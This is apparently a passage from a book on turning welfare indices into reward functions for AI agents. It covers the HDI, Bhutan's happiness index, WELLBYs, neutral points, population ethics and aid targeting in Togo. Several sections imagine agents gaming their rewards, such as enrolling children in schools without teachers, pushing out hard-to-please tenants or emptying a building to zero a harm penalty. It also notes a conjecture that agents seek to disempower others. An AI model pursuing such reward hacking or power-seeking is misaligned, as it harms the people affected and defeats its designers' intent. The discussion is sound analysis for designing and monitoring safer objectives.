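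The Human Development Index uses range normalisation with fixed ends, so a new option can't shift the scale the way the plan to turn the boiler off did for the tenants. But UNDP has to choose the ends, and it also gives the three dimensions equal weight. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, calls equal weighting transparent but "essentially arbitrary".

### The price of a year of life

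The HDI implies an exchange rate between income and life expectancy. Because the formula multiplies the three indices, a small percentage fall in one cancels an equal percentage rise in another. If y is income and LE is life expectancy, one more year of life raises the health index by a fraction 1/(LE − 20), and one more dollar raises the income index by a fraction 1/(y ln(y/100)). The income that exactly offsets one year of life is therefore about:

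y × ln(y/100) / (LE − 20)

Before 2010, UNDP averaged the three indices instead of multiplying them. The table applies both methods to two imaginary countries, using the current goalposts. The last two rows assume education indices of 0.4 and 0.9.

| | Poorer country | Richer country |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Life expectancy | 60 | 80 |
| Income traded for one year of life | $58 | $5,200 |
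| The same, if the indices are averaged | $102 | $5,100 |
| Rise in HDI from one more year of life | 0.0037 | 0.0051 |
| The same, if the indices are averaged | 0.0051 | 0.0051 |

An agent rewarded with the HDI would reject a health programme that added a year to life expectancy in the poorer country but lowered income there by $60 per person.

The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, criticised the index on these grounds when UNDP switched to multiplying its components. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated that, under the index, a year of life was worth $0.51 in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A year of life was worth over 17,000 times more in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher. A policy that shortened life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year would have counted as progress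 if it raised income by 52 cents per person.

The Zimbabwean figure is so low partly because of the goalpost for minimum income, which was $163 in 2010, when Zimbabwe's income was about $176. When income is that close to the minimum, each extra dollar raises the income index by a large percentage, so a small gain in income can offset a large loss of life expectancy. With today's minimum of $100, the same data would give about $3.70, which is still absurdly low.

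Francisco Rodríguez, then head of research at UNDP's Human Development Report Office, defended the new formula in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that the HDI is an index of capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to live lives they find meaningful, rather than a utility function or a social welfare function. Multiplying the dimensions makes each one matter more when a country does badly in it, which seems right for a country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic. In his view, the dollar figures differ so much because an extra dollar adds almost nothing to capabilities in a rich country.

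That explains most of the gap in dollars, but not the gap in the fifth row of the table. Even without converting to dollars, an extra year of life adds less to the poorer country's HDI. Ravallion (2010) had similarly argued in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* that the new formula reduced the weight on longevity itself, especially in poor countries. He also noted that Rodríguez was inconsistent in dismissing trade-offs as irrelevant while criticising the old index for keeping them constant.

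Ravallion preferred an index devised by Satya Chakravarty, which also makes a dimension matter more when it is low. But *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* (Zambrano, 2017) found that Chakravarty's indices gave more sensible trade-offs and the HDI more sensible rankings of countries. Zambrano traced both problems to particular axioms and showed how to build an index that avoids both problems.

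For a reward function, Rodríguez's defence comes close to an argument against using the HDI at all. A reader of a league table can treat the index as a rough picture of capabilities and ignore its trade-offs, but an agent that maximises the index will act on them. It would favour schooling most. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the new index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. With Benin's figures, the index values one more year of average adult schooling at about $1,170 of income, compared with $340 for one more year of life expectancy. The agent would therefore give up about three years of life expectancy for that year of schooling.

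### Averages that hide people

The Human Development Index compares people only by averaging their outcomes. A year of life counts the same for everyone in a country, which a utilitarian might accept, but so does a dollar, because the United Nations Development Programme averages incomes before it takes the logarithm.

Suppose everybody in one country has $10,000, while in another country half the people have $1,000 and half have $19,000. Both countries have an income index of 0.70. A utilitarian who thinks that welfare rises with the logarithm of income would take the logarithm of each person's income before averaging, which gives the unequal country 0.57.

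UNDP also publishes an inequality-adjusted HDI. It multiplies each dimension's index by the ratio of the geometric mean of people's values to their ordinary average. The unequal country's income index then falls to 0.30, much lower than the diminishing value of money would justify. The adjustment therefore includes a further penalty for inequality, which a utilitarian would have to leave out. Adjusting all three dimensions lowered Nepal's 2023 HDI from 0.622 to 0.437.

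Neither version of the Human Development Index shows whether the people who die young are also the ones with little money and schooling. To measure this overlap, UNDP would need all the data on each person from a single survey, which most countries don't have.

### Thresholds in Bhutan

Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index starts with individuals. Surveyors ask people about 33 indicators in nine domains, including health, time use, culture and community. Each indicator has a sufficiency threshold, such as eight hours of sleep, and anything above the threshold earns no extra credit. A person counts as happy if they reach the threshold in at least 66% of the indicators, by weight. The index is:

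1 − (share of people not yet happy × their average shortfall)

In 2010, 59.1% of people were not yet happy, and those people fell short in an average of 43.4% of the weighted indicators. The index was therefore 1 − 0.591 × 0.434, or about 0.743. By 2022 it had risen to 0.781.

Researchers set the index's thresholds and weights, giving the nine domains equal weight. They assume that the same thresholds suit everybody, although some people are rested after seven hours of sleep. The index still has an advantage as a reward, because nobody can become a utility monster. Once a person has enough in every domain, further gains to them don't raise the total.

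But the 66% line would distort an agent's choices. If Ann reaches the threshold in 60% of the indicators and the agent lifts her to 66%, her whole shortfall of 40 points disappears from the index. If it lifts Ben from 20% to 40%, his shortfall shrinks by only 20 points. The agent would earn twice as much reward for helping Ann slightly as for helping Ben a lot. It could also let somebody who has enough of everything fall to 66% without losing any reward.

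### Letting people choose the weights

In 2011 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched the Better Life Index, which instead lets users choose the weights. It scores countries on 11 topics, such as housing, jobs and the environment. Each visitor to the website rates the importance of every topic from 0 to 5, and these ratings are used as weights to average each country's scores.

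An index might score one country 0.9 for health and 0.4 for income, and a second country 0.6 and 0.8. If Ann rates the importance of health 5 and income 1, the first country has the higher weighted average, 0.82 to 0.63. If Ben gives the opposite ratings, the second country ranks higher, 0.77 to 0.48.

The index doesn't have to resolve this disagreement, because Ann and Ben each get their own ranking and nobody adds their welfare together. An agent acting for both needs a single set of weights. A designer could average all site visitors' ratings, but they are self-selected, and an average rating doesn't show how much better off Ann or Ben would be.

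### One point of life satisfaction for one year

Asking people about life as a whole avoids having to assign weights to health or income, since each respondent weighs these themselves. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their lives nowadays, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). A well-being-adjusted life-year, or WELLBY, is a change of one point on this scale for one person for one year.

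HM Treasury's 2021 guidance on well-being priced a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from the price of a QALY, and the higher one from the effect of extra income on reported life satisfaction. If better heating raised forty tenants' satisfaction by half a point each for three months, the gain would be 40 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 5 WELLBYs, worth £65,000. The price is the same for rich and poor tenants, so this calculation doesn't need the income weights that willingness-to-pay calculations need.

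The WELLBY is the closest measure governments use to a utilitarian reward, because it produces one number per person and analysts add the numbers. The UK Treasury sets the monetary value of a WELLBY, but analysts need that value only when they compare well-being with money. They can rank two free changes to a heating schedule using life-satisfaction points alone.

Adding the points assumes unit comparability, meaning that everyone's points are the same size. It also assumes that a rise from 3 to 4 is as large as a rise from 7 to 8. As with the scores for the heating plans, if the group is fixed and everyone's points are the same size, it doesn't matter whether a 7 means the same to two respondents, though critics often raise this question. But the size of a point may differ between people. If Ben answers only between 4 and 6 in circumstances where Ann would range from 2 to 8, a one-point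 gain for him represents as much as a three-point gain for her.

People use life satisfaction scales differently. In 2014 Viola Angelini and colleagues studied people aged 50 and over in ten European countries, who had rated their own lives and those of the same fictional characters. Differences in how respondents used the scale explained a large part of the gaps in reported life satisfaction between countries.

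Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang raised a deeper objection in 2019. The answers only rank levels of well-being, so stretching part of the scale can reverse a comparison of averages. Suppose everyone in one building answers 6, while in another half answer 3 and half answer 8. The first building has the higher average, 6 to 5.5. But if each step above 6 represents three times as much welfare as each step below, the 8 becomes a 12 and the second building has the higher average, 7.5 to 6.

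This shows only that the ranking could be wrong. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald reported in 2022 that people who give low ratings to their job, partner or neighborhood are more likely to leave, and that the likelihood changes roughly linearly with the rating. This pattern would be unlikely if the steps between ratings were very uneven. It is decent evidence for using averages over large groups, but the heating agent can't use it to determine whether Ben's points are larger than Ann's.

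### The UN's search for a headline number

The UN's "Beyond GDP" project is the latest attempt to agree on a measure of progress other than gross domestic product, the value of what an economy produces. In May 2026 the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators, including life satisfaction, homicides, loneliness and air pollution. A dashboard doesn't require weighting the indicators against each other, but the group acknowledges that it can't show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another worsens.

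The experts therefore wanted a few headline numbers as well, but couldn't agree on any. They described two options. One adjusts household income up or down according to how a country's inequality compares with a fixed reference level. The other reduces that adjusted figure when the country falls short of a benchmark in health, environmental quality or another dimension. They wanted the size of each reduction to reflect people's preferences, but suitable estimates exist for only some dimensions, such as life expectancy.

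Governments are also divided over headline numbers. The United Nations (2026) reports that some contributors to a September paper wanted none, some wanted a few and others wanted a single index. Talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia and are meant to lead to a General Assembly resolution.

A minister can look at 31 indicators and use judgment, but a reward function has to combine them into one number. Some sets of weights may be better than others, but the UN has no agreed set that a designer could adopt.

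### Carrying the indices into AI

In 2020, the engineering body IEEE published IEEE 7010, a standard that applies the dashboard approach to AI. It recommends that developers consult users and others affected by a system, choose well-being indicators with them, collect data before and after release, and use the results to improve the system. The indicators cover areas such as life satisfaction, health, community, work and the environment. The standard doesn't combine the indicators into a single score and leaves the choice of weights to whoever acts on the results.

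In his 2020 paper *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Jonathan Stray considers how companies could direct recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos people see, towards well-being. He wants communities to help choose the measures of well-being, and companies to keep checking whether the short-term signals an algorithm can learn from still predict long-term well-being.

One of the paper's cases is Facebook, which announced in January 2018 that it would promote "meaningful social interactions" because research linked them to well-being. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, the company pursued this aim with a points system in which a like was worth 1, a reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30. Angry arguments produce many comments, and Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. Some European political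 parties told the company that they had shifted towards more negative messages as a result.

Facebook had motives other than maximising welfare, including concern about a decline in people's activity on the site. The case is still useful evidence, because the measure came from research on well-being and a real system optimised it for a very large population. The research concerned contact between people who care about each other, but the points also rewarded arguments between strangers.

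Well-being tests now exist for language models too, such as the Flourishing AI Benchmark, introduced in 2025. It has 1,229 questions covering seven dimensions, including relationships, health, meaning and faith. Other language models grade many of the answers, and the benchmark combines the dimension scores with a geometric mean, as the HDI does. The best of the first 28 models tested scored 72 out of 100.

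These scores rate a model's answers, so a score can rise without any user's life improving. Because the overall score is a geometric mean, one weak dimension can also pull it down, and a model that gives excellent advice about health and money can do badly because the judges dislike its answers about faith. Someone who doesn't think faith contributes to welfare would object to training a model on that score.

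### When an index becomes the target

National indices are mostly used to monitor countries, but governments still have reasons to raise their scores without improving anything else. The World Bank's Doing Business index, which ranked countries on business regulation, is a well-documented case. Governments set targets for their rank. In most countries the index covered only the largest business city, so a reform there could raise the country's score without changing anything elsewhere. The Bank ended the index in 2021 after reviews found that its staff had altered data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia.

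The HDI's income component can be distorted by manipulated data, much as the World Bank's Doing Business index was, although that index didn't measure welfare. Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about a third.

Small exaggerations would be hard to notice. If a country with Benin's figures overstated its income by 10%, its HDI would rise by about 0.0045. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, while before 2020 it rose by about 0.005 a year.

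An agent rewarded with the Human Development Index (HDI) could raise it without falsifying any data. One component, expected years of schooling, is calculated from current enrolment and doesn't measure learning. If the agent enrolled every child in Benin for 18 years, in schools without teachers, the country's HDI would rise from 0.515 to 0.594 and UNDP would move it from "low" to "medium" human development. A government could try this too, but parents would complain and ministers care about more than the index. The agent would optimize only the index unless its designer added something else to the reward.

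Indices are also published too slowly to train an agent directly. The UN expert group reports that several of its indicators lag by two to four years, and an agent that makes hourly adjustments would need feedback much sooner. A designer would have to train it on a model's predictions of the index instead. The agent could then exploit errors in the predictions as well as gaps in the index, and the official figures might not show this for years.

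That delay is less of a problem if the designer uses the index to check the agent rather than to reward it. The landlord could set the heating agent's reward by other means and have an independent surveyor ask the tenants about their life satisfaction twice a year, without giving the agent the answers. Forty replies would be too few to detect a small change, but a large fall in satisfaction would be a reason to stop the agent and find out what it had done.

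## The zero point of welfare and the size of the population

On a life-satisfaction scale from 0 to 10, 0 is the lowest answer a respondent can give. It doesn't necessarily mark the point where a life stops being good for the person living it. An agent that adds up satisfaction points can ignore this difference as long as the same people exist whatever it does. If its actions change the number of people, it needs a zero point, the level above which a life adds to the total and below which it subtracts.

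With a zero point of z and n people, the total is:

Σ(wᵢ − z) = Σwᵢ − nz

If n is the same for every option, nz cancels out, like the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores. If n varies, each extra person means subtracting another z points. The table compares 100 people at 6 with 150 people at 5.

| Zero point | 100 people at 6 | 150 people at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 750 |
| 2 | 400 | 450 |
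| 3 | 300 | 300 |
| 4 | 200 | 150 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 |

The larger population ranks higher than the smaller one when the zero point is below 3 and lower when it is above 3, even though each person's life is the same in every row.

### A constant added to every step

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, with time steps in place of people. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every step's reward adds c/(1−γ) to the discounted total of every policy, where γ is the discount factor, so the best policy stays the best. In a task that can end, a positive constant adds more to the totals of policies that keep the task going longer.

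*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small test environments, includes two tasks that isolate the effect. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode early. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. The two reward functions differ only by a constant, but the best policy is to continue until time runs out in the first task and to end the episode immediately in the second.

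An agent receives nothing after an episode ends, which amounts to a reward of 0 for every step it misses. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found that this makes always-positive rewards unsuitable for tasks the agent should finish, and always-negative rewards unsuitable for tasks where it should survive. One remedy is to learn a separate reward for the state after the episode ends, although this needed more data than the standard method in the paper's experiments.

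In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a similar result for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. If its rewards are never negative and it can still earn some reward, it avoids any action certain to end its existence. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Subtracting slightly more than 1 from rewards between 0 and 1 turns the first kind of agent into the second. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device, so that an agent would shut itself down once it became capable of doing so, but they admit that a self-destructive agent would also be dangerous.

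Rewards learned from human comparisons are especially prone to this problem because comparisons don't determine the additive constant. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that an arbitrary constant can then determine whether ending a task looks desirable. Researchers often avoid the problem by making every episode the same length, which corresponds to holding the population fixed.

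### Where people place the neutral point

In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) calls a life neutral if it has the same welfare as a life with nothing good or bad in it. For a hedonist, that would be a life without pleasure or pain. The definition doesn't identify the number such a life would get on a questionnaire.

Researchers have tried asking people. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight estimates, all converted to a scale from 0 to 10:

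| What respondents judged | Estimate | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| When life is worse than dying (Ghana and Kenya) | 0.56 | 70 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79 |
| How much lifetime to trade for better health | 2.00 | 75 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800 |
| When they would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800 |
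| When satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 5.30 | 128 |
| The lowest acceptable level for an extra year of life | 6.05 | 101 |

The average estimate is 2.82, or 2.58 when weighted by sample size. One survey in Brazil, China and the UK supplied both of the large samples, which account for 88% of the weight in the second figure. Four of the estimates also come from scales that mix different kinds of well-being.

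The wording of the question seems to matter more than the sample. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* reports both the 1.26 and the 5.30 from one pilot study, and describes its findings as only indicative. Questions about death probably measure more than welfare, since someone with a miserable life may want to keep living for their children.

In the example of 100 people at 6 and 150 at 5, a zero point of 2.82 gives totals of 318 and 327. The larger population wins, but by so little that I wouldn't let

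 an agent act on it. A zero point of 0.56 or 5.30 would settle the matter clearly, in opposite directions.

The zero point also affects decisions about saving lives. Dupret and Plant consider a person who would live another 30 years at a satisfaction of 7. Saving that person is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 well-being-adjusted life-years if the zero point is 5, and (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 if it is 2. Raising 100 people's satisfaction by one point for a year is worth 100 at either zero point, so an agent choosing between the two would raise satisfaction if the zero point is 5 and save the person if it is 2.

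Dupret and Plant find no good way to choose the zero point by argument alone. If it is 5, extending the life of anyone who answers 4 counts as making things worse, and many people worldwide answer below 5. If it is 0, no life could be bad, even one of constant agony. Any number in between looks arbitrary. They suggest that the right zero point may depend on the theory of welfare. A hedonist has a natural neutral point in the middle of a happiness scale, while someone who thinks welfare is a person's own judgment of their life could let each person set their own zero point.

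### Total, average and critical-level rewards

Even with an agreed neutral point, a designer has to decide how the number of people should count. If w is welfare measured from the neutral point, three common rules are:

- Total: R = Σwᵢ
- Average: R = Σwᵢ / n
- Critical-level: R = Σ(wᵢ − k), with k above 0

Thornley explains that critical-level views subtract a positive constant from each person's welfare before adding up the total. This puts the zero point above the neutral point, so a life with welfare between the two points is good for the person who lives it but lowers the reward.

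Each rule gives an agent different reasons to change who is in the sum. Here three tenants have welfare of 8, 6 and 1, and k is 2:

| Change | Total | Average | Critical-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | 9 |
| The tenant at 1 drops out | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| A tenant at 3 joins | 18 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Ten tenants at 1 join | 25 | 1.9 | −1 |

An agent rewarded for total welfare gains by adding anyone whose life is above neutral, even in an overcrowded building. An agent rewarded for average welfare gains by removing anyone below the average, and each removal raises the average, so someone else may then fall below it. The critical-level agent gains by removing anyone whose welfare is below the critical level of 2.

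If the tenant at 1 merely moves out, the reward stops counting his welfare, which may not have changed. If he dies, the result depends on how the designer calculates the average. Suppose all three tenants would otherwise live for two periods at the same welfare levels. If the reward in each period is the average welfare of those alive, it totals 5 + 5 = 10 when everyone lives and 5 + 7 = 12 when the worst-off tenant dies after the first period. If the reward is the average of each tenant's total lifetime welfare, it is 10 when everyone lives and about 9.7 when he dies early, since he still counts after his death. The lifetime average therefore removes this reason to kill, but the agent can still raise it by preventing the birth of anyone who would be worse off than average.

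Rewards that count only harms are worse still. A casualty penalty can't rise above 0, and it is certain to be 0 only when nobody is left to be harmed. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for each tenant who goes to hospital. If each of forty tenants has a 2% chance of going this year, the expected reward is −0.8. Better heating might raise it to −0.4, but emptying the building would raise it to 0.

A heavy penalty for deaths doesn't necessarily help. Everybody dies eventually, so an agent that plans over whole lifetimes without discounting incurs the same penalty for each living person whether they die now or in fifty years. The penalty gives the agent no reason to postpone a death, and it also penalizes every birth, because each person born will die. Counting the good parts of people's lives as well as the harms would give the agent a reason to keep them alive.

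### The repugnant conclusion

The total view implies that, however many people have excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit described this implication in 1984 and called it the repugnant conclusion. For example, ten billion people with a welfare of 90 each have a total of 900 billion, while a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 1,000 billion. Arrhenius, paraphrasing Parfit, imagines the larger population working on assembly lines, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak.

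The average view avoids this conclusion but has an odd implication of its own. If everyone is tortured and has a welfare of −10, it implies that having children who will be tortured with a welfare of −9 is better than not having them, because they raise the average.

A critical level of 2 also avoids the repugnant conclusion, since each life at 1 lowers the reward by 1. But adding 100 people at 1 lowers the reward by 100, while adding ten people at −5 lowers it by only 70, so the agent would rather create ten people with bad lives than 100 with mildly good ones. Arrhenius calls this kind of preference the sadistic conclusion.

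Compromises between total and average welfare have a similar problem. Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a number that grows more and more slowly with the population, such as 1 for one person, 1.9 for two and 2.71 for three. Arrhenius's example starts with one person whose welfare is 100. Adding two people with welfare 1 each gives a score of about 92, while adding one person with welfare −1 gives about 94, so Ng's formula ranks adding the unhappy person above adding the two happy ones.

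Theodore Sider devised a rule that counts the best-off person's welfare in full and discounts the welfare of people with good lives more heavily the lower they rank. If each rank gets 0.9 times the weight of the rank above it, two people with welfare of 10 score 19. Two people with welfare of 10.95 and 9 score 19.05, although their total welfare is lower and less equally distributed. Sider rejected the rule because it favors inequality.

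### Arrhenius's impossibility results

These failures could mean that nobody has found the right formula yet. Arrhenius argues that there isn't one. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, sets out a simple version of the argument, based on four principles from Arrhenius:

- Quality: some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
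- Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with good lives doesn't make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: if a few people are well off, and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to be at a given level in between.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, that population is better.

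Suppose the population that the quality principle describes is ten people at welfare 90. Dominance addition implies that raising them to 91 and adding 1,000 people at 1 makes the population no worse. Inequality aversion implies that 1,010 people at 2 are at least as good as this mixed population, if 1,000 is enough people for the principle to apply. Egalitarian dominance implies that 1,010 people at 3 are better than 1,010 at 2, and therefore better than the original ten. But the quality principle implies that 1,010 people at 3 are no better than the original ten, so no reward function that gives each population one number can respect all four principles.

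Arrhenius's 2000 theorem uses six conditions. The last column shows which rules break each condition, covering the rules discussed so far and maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member.

| Condition | What it requires | Broken by |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | With equal numbers, a population is better if all its members are better off than anyone in the other | None of these |
| Addition | If adding people worse off than everyone else is bad, adding more people who are worse off still is at least as bad | None of these |
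| Minimal non-extreme priority | Adding enough very happy people and one slightly unhappy one is at least as good as adding the same number of people with barely good lives | Maximin |
| No repugnant conclusion | Some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of barely good lives | Total |
| No sadistic conclusion | Adding bad lives is never better than adding good ones | Average, critical-level, Ng |
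| No anti-egalitarian conclusion | An equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average | Sider |

Some philosophers simply accept the repugnant conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore proved another theorem that doesn't rule it out directly. Its five conditions are:

- Egalitarian dominance, as before.
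- General non-extreme priority: giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely good ones makes up for a slight loss to one person.
- Non-elitism: a slight loss to one person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- Weak non-sadism: some number of bad lives is so bad that adding them is no better than adding any number of good lives.
- Weak quality addition: whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

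The total view violates the last condition. It ranks a population of a billion people at −90 and a trillion at 1, with a total welfare of 910 billion, above a population of ten billion people at 90, with a total of 900 billion. Someone who accepts the trillion dull lives may still object to the billion terrible ones.

The theorem assumes that a finite series of small steps connects an excellent life to a terrible one. Erik Carlson and others have questioned this, since perhaps no amount of mild pleasure can match the value of love or autonomy. If such goods always take priority, a ranking can meet all five conditions. But an agent that followed it would give up any amount of ordinary comfort for the smallest increase in expected love or autonomy, which seems a poor policy for managing a building or for any other task.

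### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

Eckersley thinks these theorems matter for AI systems that affect who lives and how well, such as one that allocates doctors' time. Learning the objective from people wouldn't avoid the problem, because people who hold all four principles will give answers that form the same cycle. Mixing total and average welfare at a fixed rate wouldn't avoid it either. A mix that gives them equal influence for eight billion people gives the total a thousand times as much influence as the average for eight trillion.

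Eckersley proposes making the objective uncertain instead. One way is to let the agent leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. In a circle like the one above, it has to leave at least two pairs unranked, because if only one were unranked, the other rankings would determine its order.

Another way is to give each possible ranking a probability. Every consistent ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the principles' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 100%, and at least one of those probabilities must be 25% or more. For a circle of n comparisons, the corresponding minimum is 1/n. The agent could then act only when one option is sufficiently more likely to be best than the next most likely option, and ask a person otherwise.

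Leaving some pairs of populations unranked still violates the theorems' principles, but spreads the violation among them. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem yields a contradiction even when unranked pairs are allowed. Eckersley counts a principle as "uncertainly" satisfied when the agent leaves the relevant pair unranked, but the principle requires one population to be at least as good as the other. Arrhenius also doubts that someone who cares only about welfare, and thinks it can be compared between people, has any reason to call two populations incomparable.

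Eckersley acknowledges that the greatest difficulty is how an agent should act when it can't rank the outcomes. Doing nothing also leads to one of those outcomes. If the agent maximises expected value across the possible rankings, it needs a common scale for them, as the trolley agent did for moral theories, and it ends up with a single complete ranking again.

A committed utilitarian can also object that one of the unwelcome conclusions may be true. Eckersley replies that adopting one would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about them. That is a good reason for caution in a public system, although people disagree about utilitarianism itself about as much.

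Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will do so only if others threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has been proved, and the second looks doubtful. An agent uncertain whether to maximize total or average welfare could still seek control of resources, because resources would help it do either. The more modest proposal, to refer a choice to people when plausible views about population disagree, doesn't depend on these conjectures.

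### Fixing the population

Most designers would rather avoid these problems by using a fixed list of the people who count. For the heating agent, the list might be this winter's forty tenants. Attracting more tenants then doesn't increase the agent's reward, the average and the total rank every option the same way, and the repugnant conclusion can't arise. A fixed list is probably the right choice for an agent that adjusts valves for one season.

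Using a fixed list of people doesn't remove the need for a zero point if someone on the list might die. The designer must still assign that person a value for the time after death, and a reward that stops counting them assigns 0. This makes death no better than the worst possible life on a raw satisfaction scale, and an improvement under a reward model whose scores are negative. If the agent can affect deaths, the designer therefore needs to choose the value of being dead deliberately, even if the agent can't affect births.

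The list also goes out of date. After twenty years most of the original tenants may have left, and an agent that counts only their welfare has no reason to maintain the boiler for their successors. Eckersley warns that pooling the preferences of existing people could similarly lead to a "dictatorship of the present" over future generations.

The landlord could update the list each year, but the agent would then have a reason to influence who joins it. The landlord could instead count flats rather than named people, which would keep the sum at forty terms as long as every flat is occupied. The agent could still gain by driving out a tenant who is hard to please. Giving it no say over who moves in or out would limit this problem, but it could still make a flat so unbearable that the tenant leaves.

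An agent that sets taxes or allocates fertility treatment can't be restricted this way, because its decisions inevitably affect who is born. Its designer could at least follow Dupret and Plant's advice to show how the results change with the zero point. If the agent prefers the same option at every zero point from 0.56 to 6.05, the disagreement between the surveys doesn't affect the choice. Between 100 people at 6 and 150 at 5, the agent's preference switches at a zero point of 3, which is within that range, so a person should decide.

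## Whose welfare gets measured

The reward can leave out a tenant whose welfare the landlord means to include. The landlord may agree that everyone in the building counts but put sensors and questionnaires in only thirty of the forty flats, so the agent has no data on the tenants in the other ten. Cal's cat, by contrast, is left out of the reward because the landlord decided that only people count.

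Whether the cat should count is an ethical question that sensors can't settle, so anyone who thinks it should has to persuade the landlord. The ten tenants only need sensors in their flats to be counted. The agent treats both cases the same way, because neither the cat nor the tenants add a term to the sum. Missing data can also hide a decision about who counts. If the landlord left those ten flats without sensors because their tenants are behind on rent, the landlord has denied them standing without saying so.

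### Adding up only the people with data

In practice, the reward is a sum over M, the set of individuals whose welfare somebody measures:

R = Σ wᵢ, for i in M

Suppose an agent has 10 units of heat to divide between Ann's flat and Ben's, and only Ann's has a sensor, so the agent's reward counts only her welfare. A tenant who gets h units has a welfare of √h, so each extra unit helps less than the last. An even split gives a reward of 2.2 and a total welfare of 4.5. Giving Ann all the heat raises the reward to 3.2 but lowers total welfare to 3.2. The recommender website lost its omitted attributes in the same way, but here the reward omits a person's welfare.

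To fill the gap with an average, the designer has to assume that Ben would respond to heat as a typical tenant does. Giving him a fixed score equal to the building's average wouldn't affect which plan is best, because it would add the same amount to every plan's score. The last column shows what happens if Ben is actually ill and gets three times as much welfare as a typical tenant from any amount of heat.

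| How the reward treats Ben | Total welfare if Ben is typical | Total welfare if Ben is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves him out | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Gives him a fixed average score | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Assumes he responds like a typical tenant | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| Measures him accurately | 4.5 | 10.0 |

The typical response doesn't reflect Ben's illness, so he gets 5 units of heat when he should get 9, which is a much smaller loss than if he were left out.

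### Phone data and cash aid in Togo

In 2020, Togo's government wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest citizens but had no register of who they were. To help the government identify them, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) surveyed a sample of phone users, trained a model to predict each person's poverty from patterns of calls and texts, and applied the model to everyone else with a phone (*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*).

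The government could afford to pay 29% of registrants in the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative areas. The table shows what share of the poorest 29% each method would have missed in those cantons and in a hypothetical national programme.

| Method | Missed in the 100 poorest cantons | Missed nationally |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
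| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Household survey (assets, family size and so on) | – | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

Paying whole areas means using an area's average in place of missing data about individuals. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* describes how to estimate averages even for places nobody has surveyed, by training a model where surveys exist and applying it elsewhere. Nationally, canton averages did almost as well as phone records for targeting aid. Within the 100 poorest cantons, they were barely better than chance because the differences that mattered were between neighbors.

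These figures cover only people with phones. In the countryside, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned one in 2018–2019. If the poor owned phones at these rates, and the model identified 47% of poor phone owners of each sex, it would reach 33% of poor rural men and 16% of poor rural women. Aiken and colleagues found that the model didn't wrongly exclude women more often than men, but they could check this only for heads of household with phone records. The true gap between men and women was probably smaller than these rates imply, since phone ownership was growing and people could register with their own SIM card on a borrowed phone.

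Registration also excluded many people. About 40% of eligible voters tried to register and 72% of those succeeded, so roughly seven in ten eligible voters would have received nothing no matter how accurate the model was.

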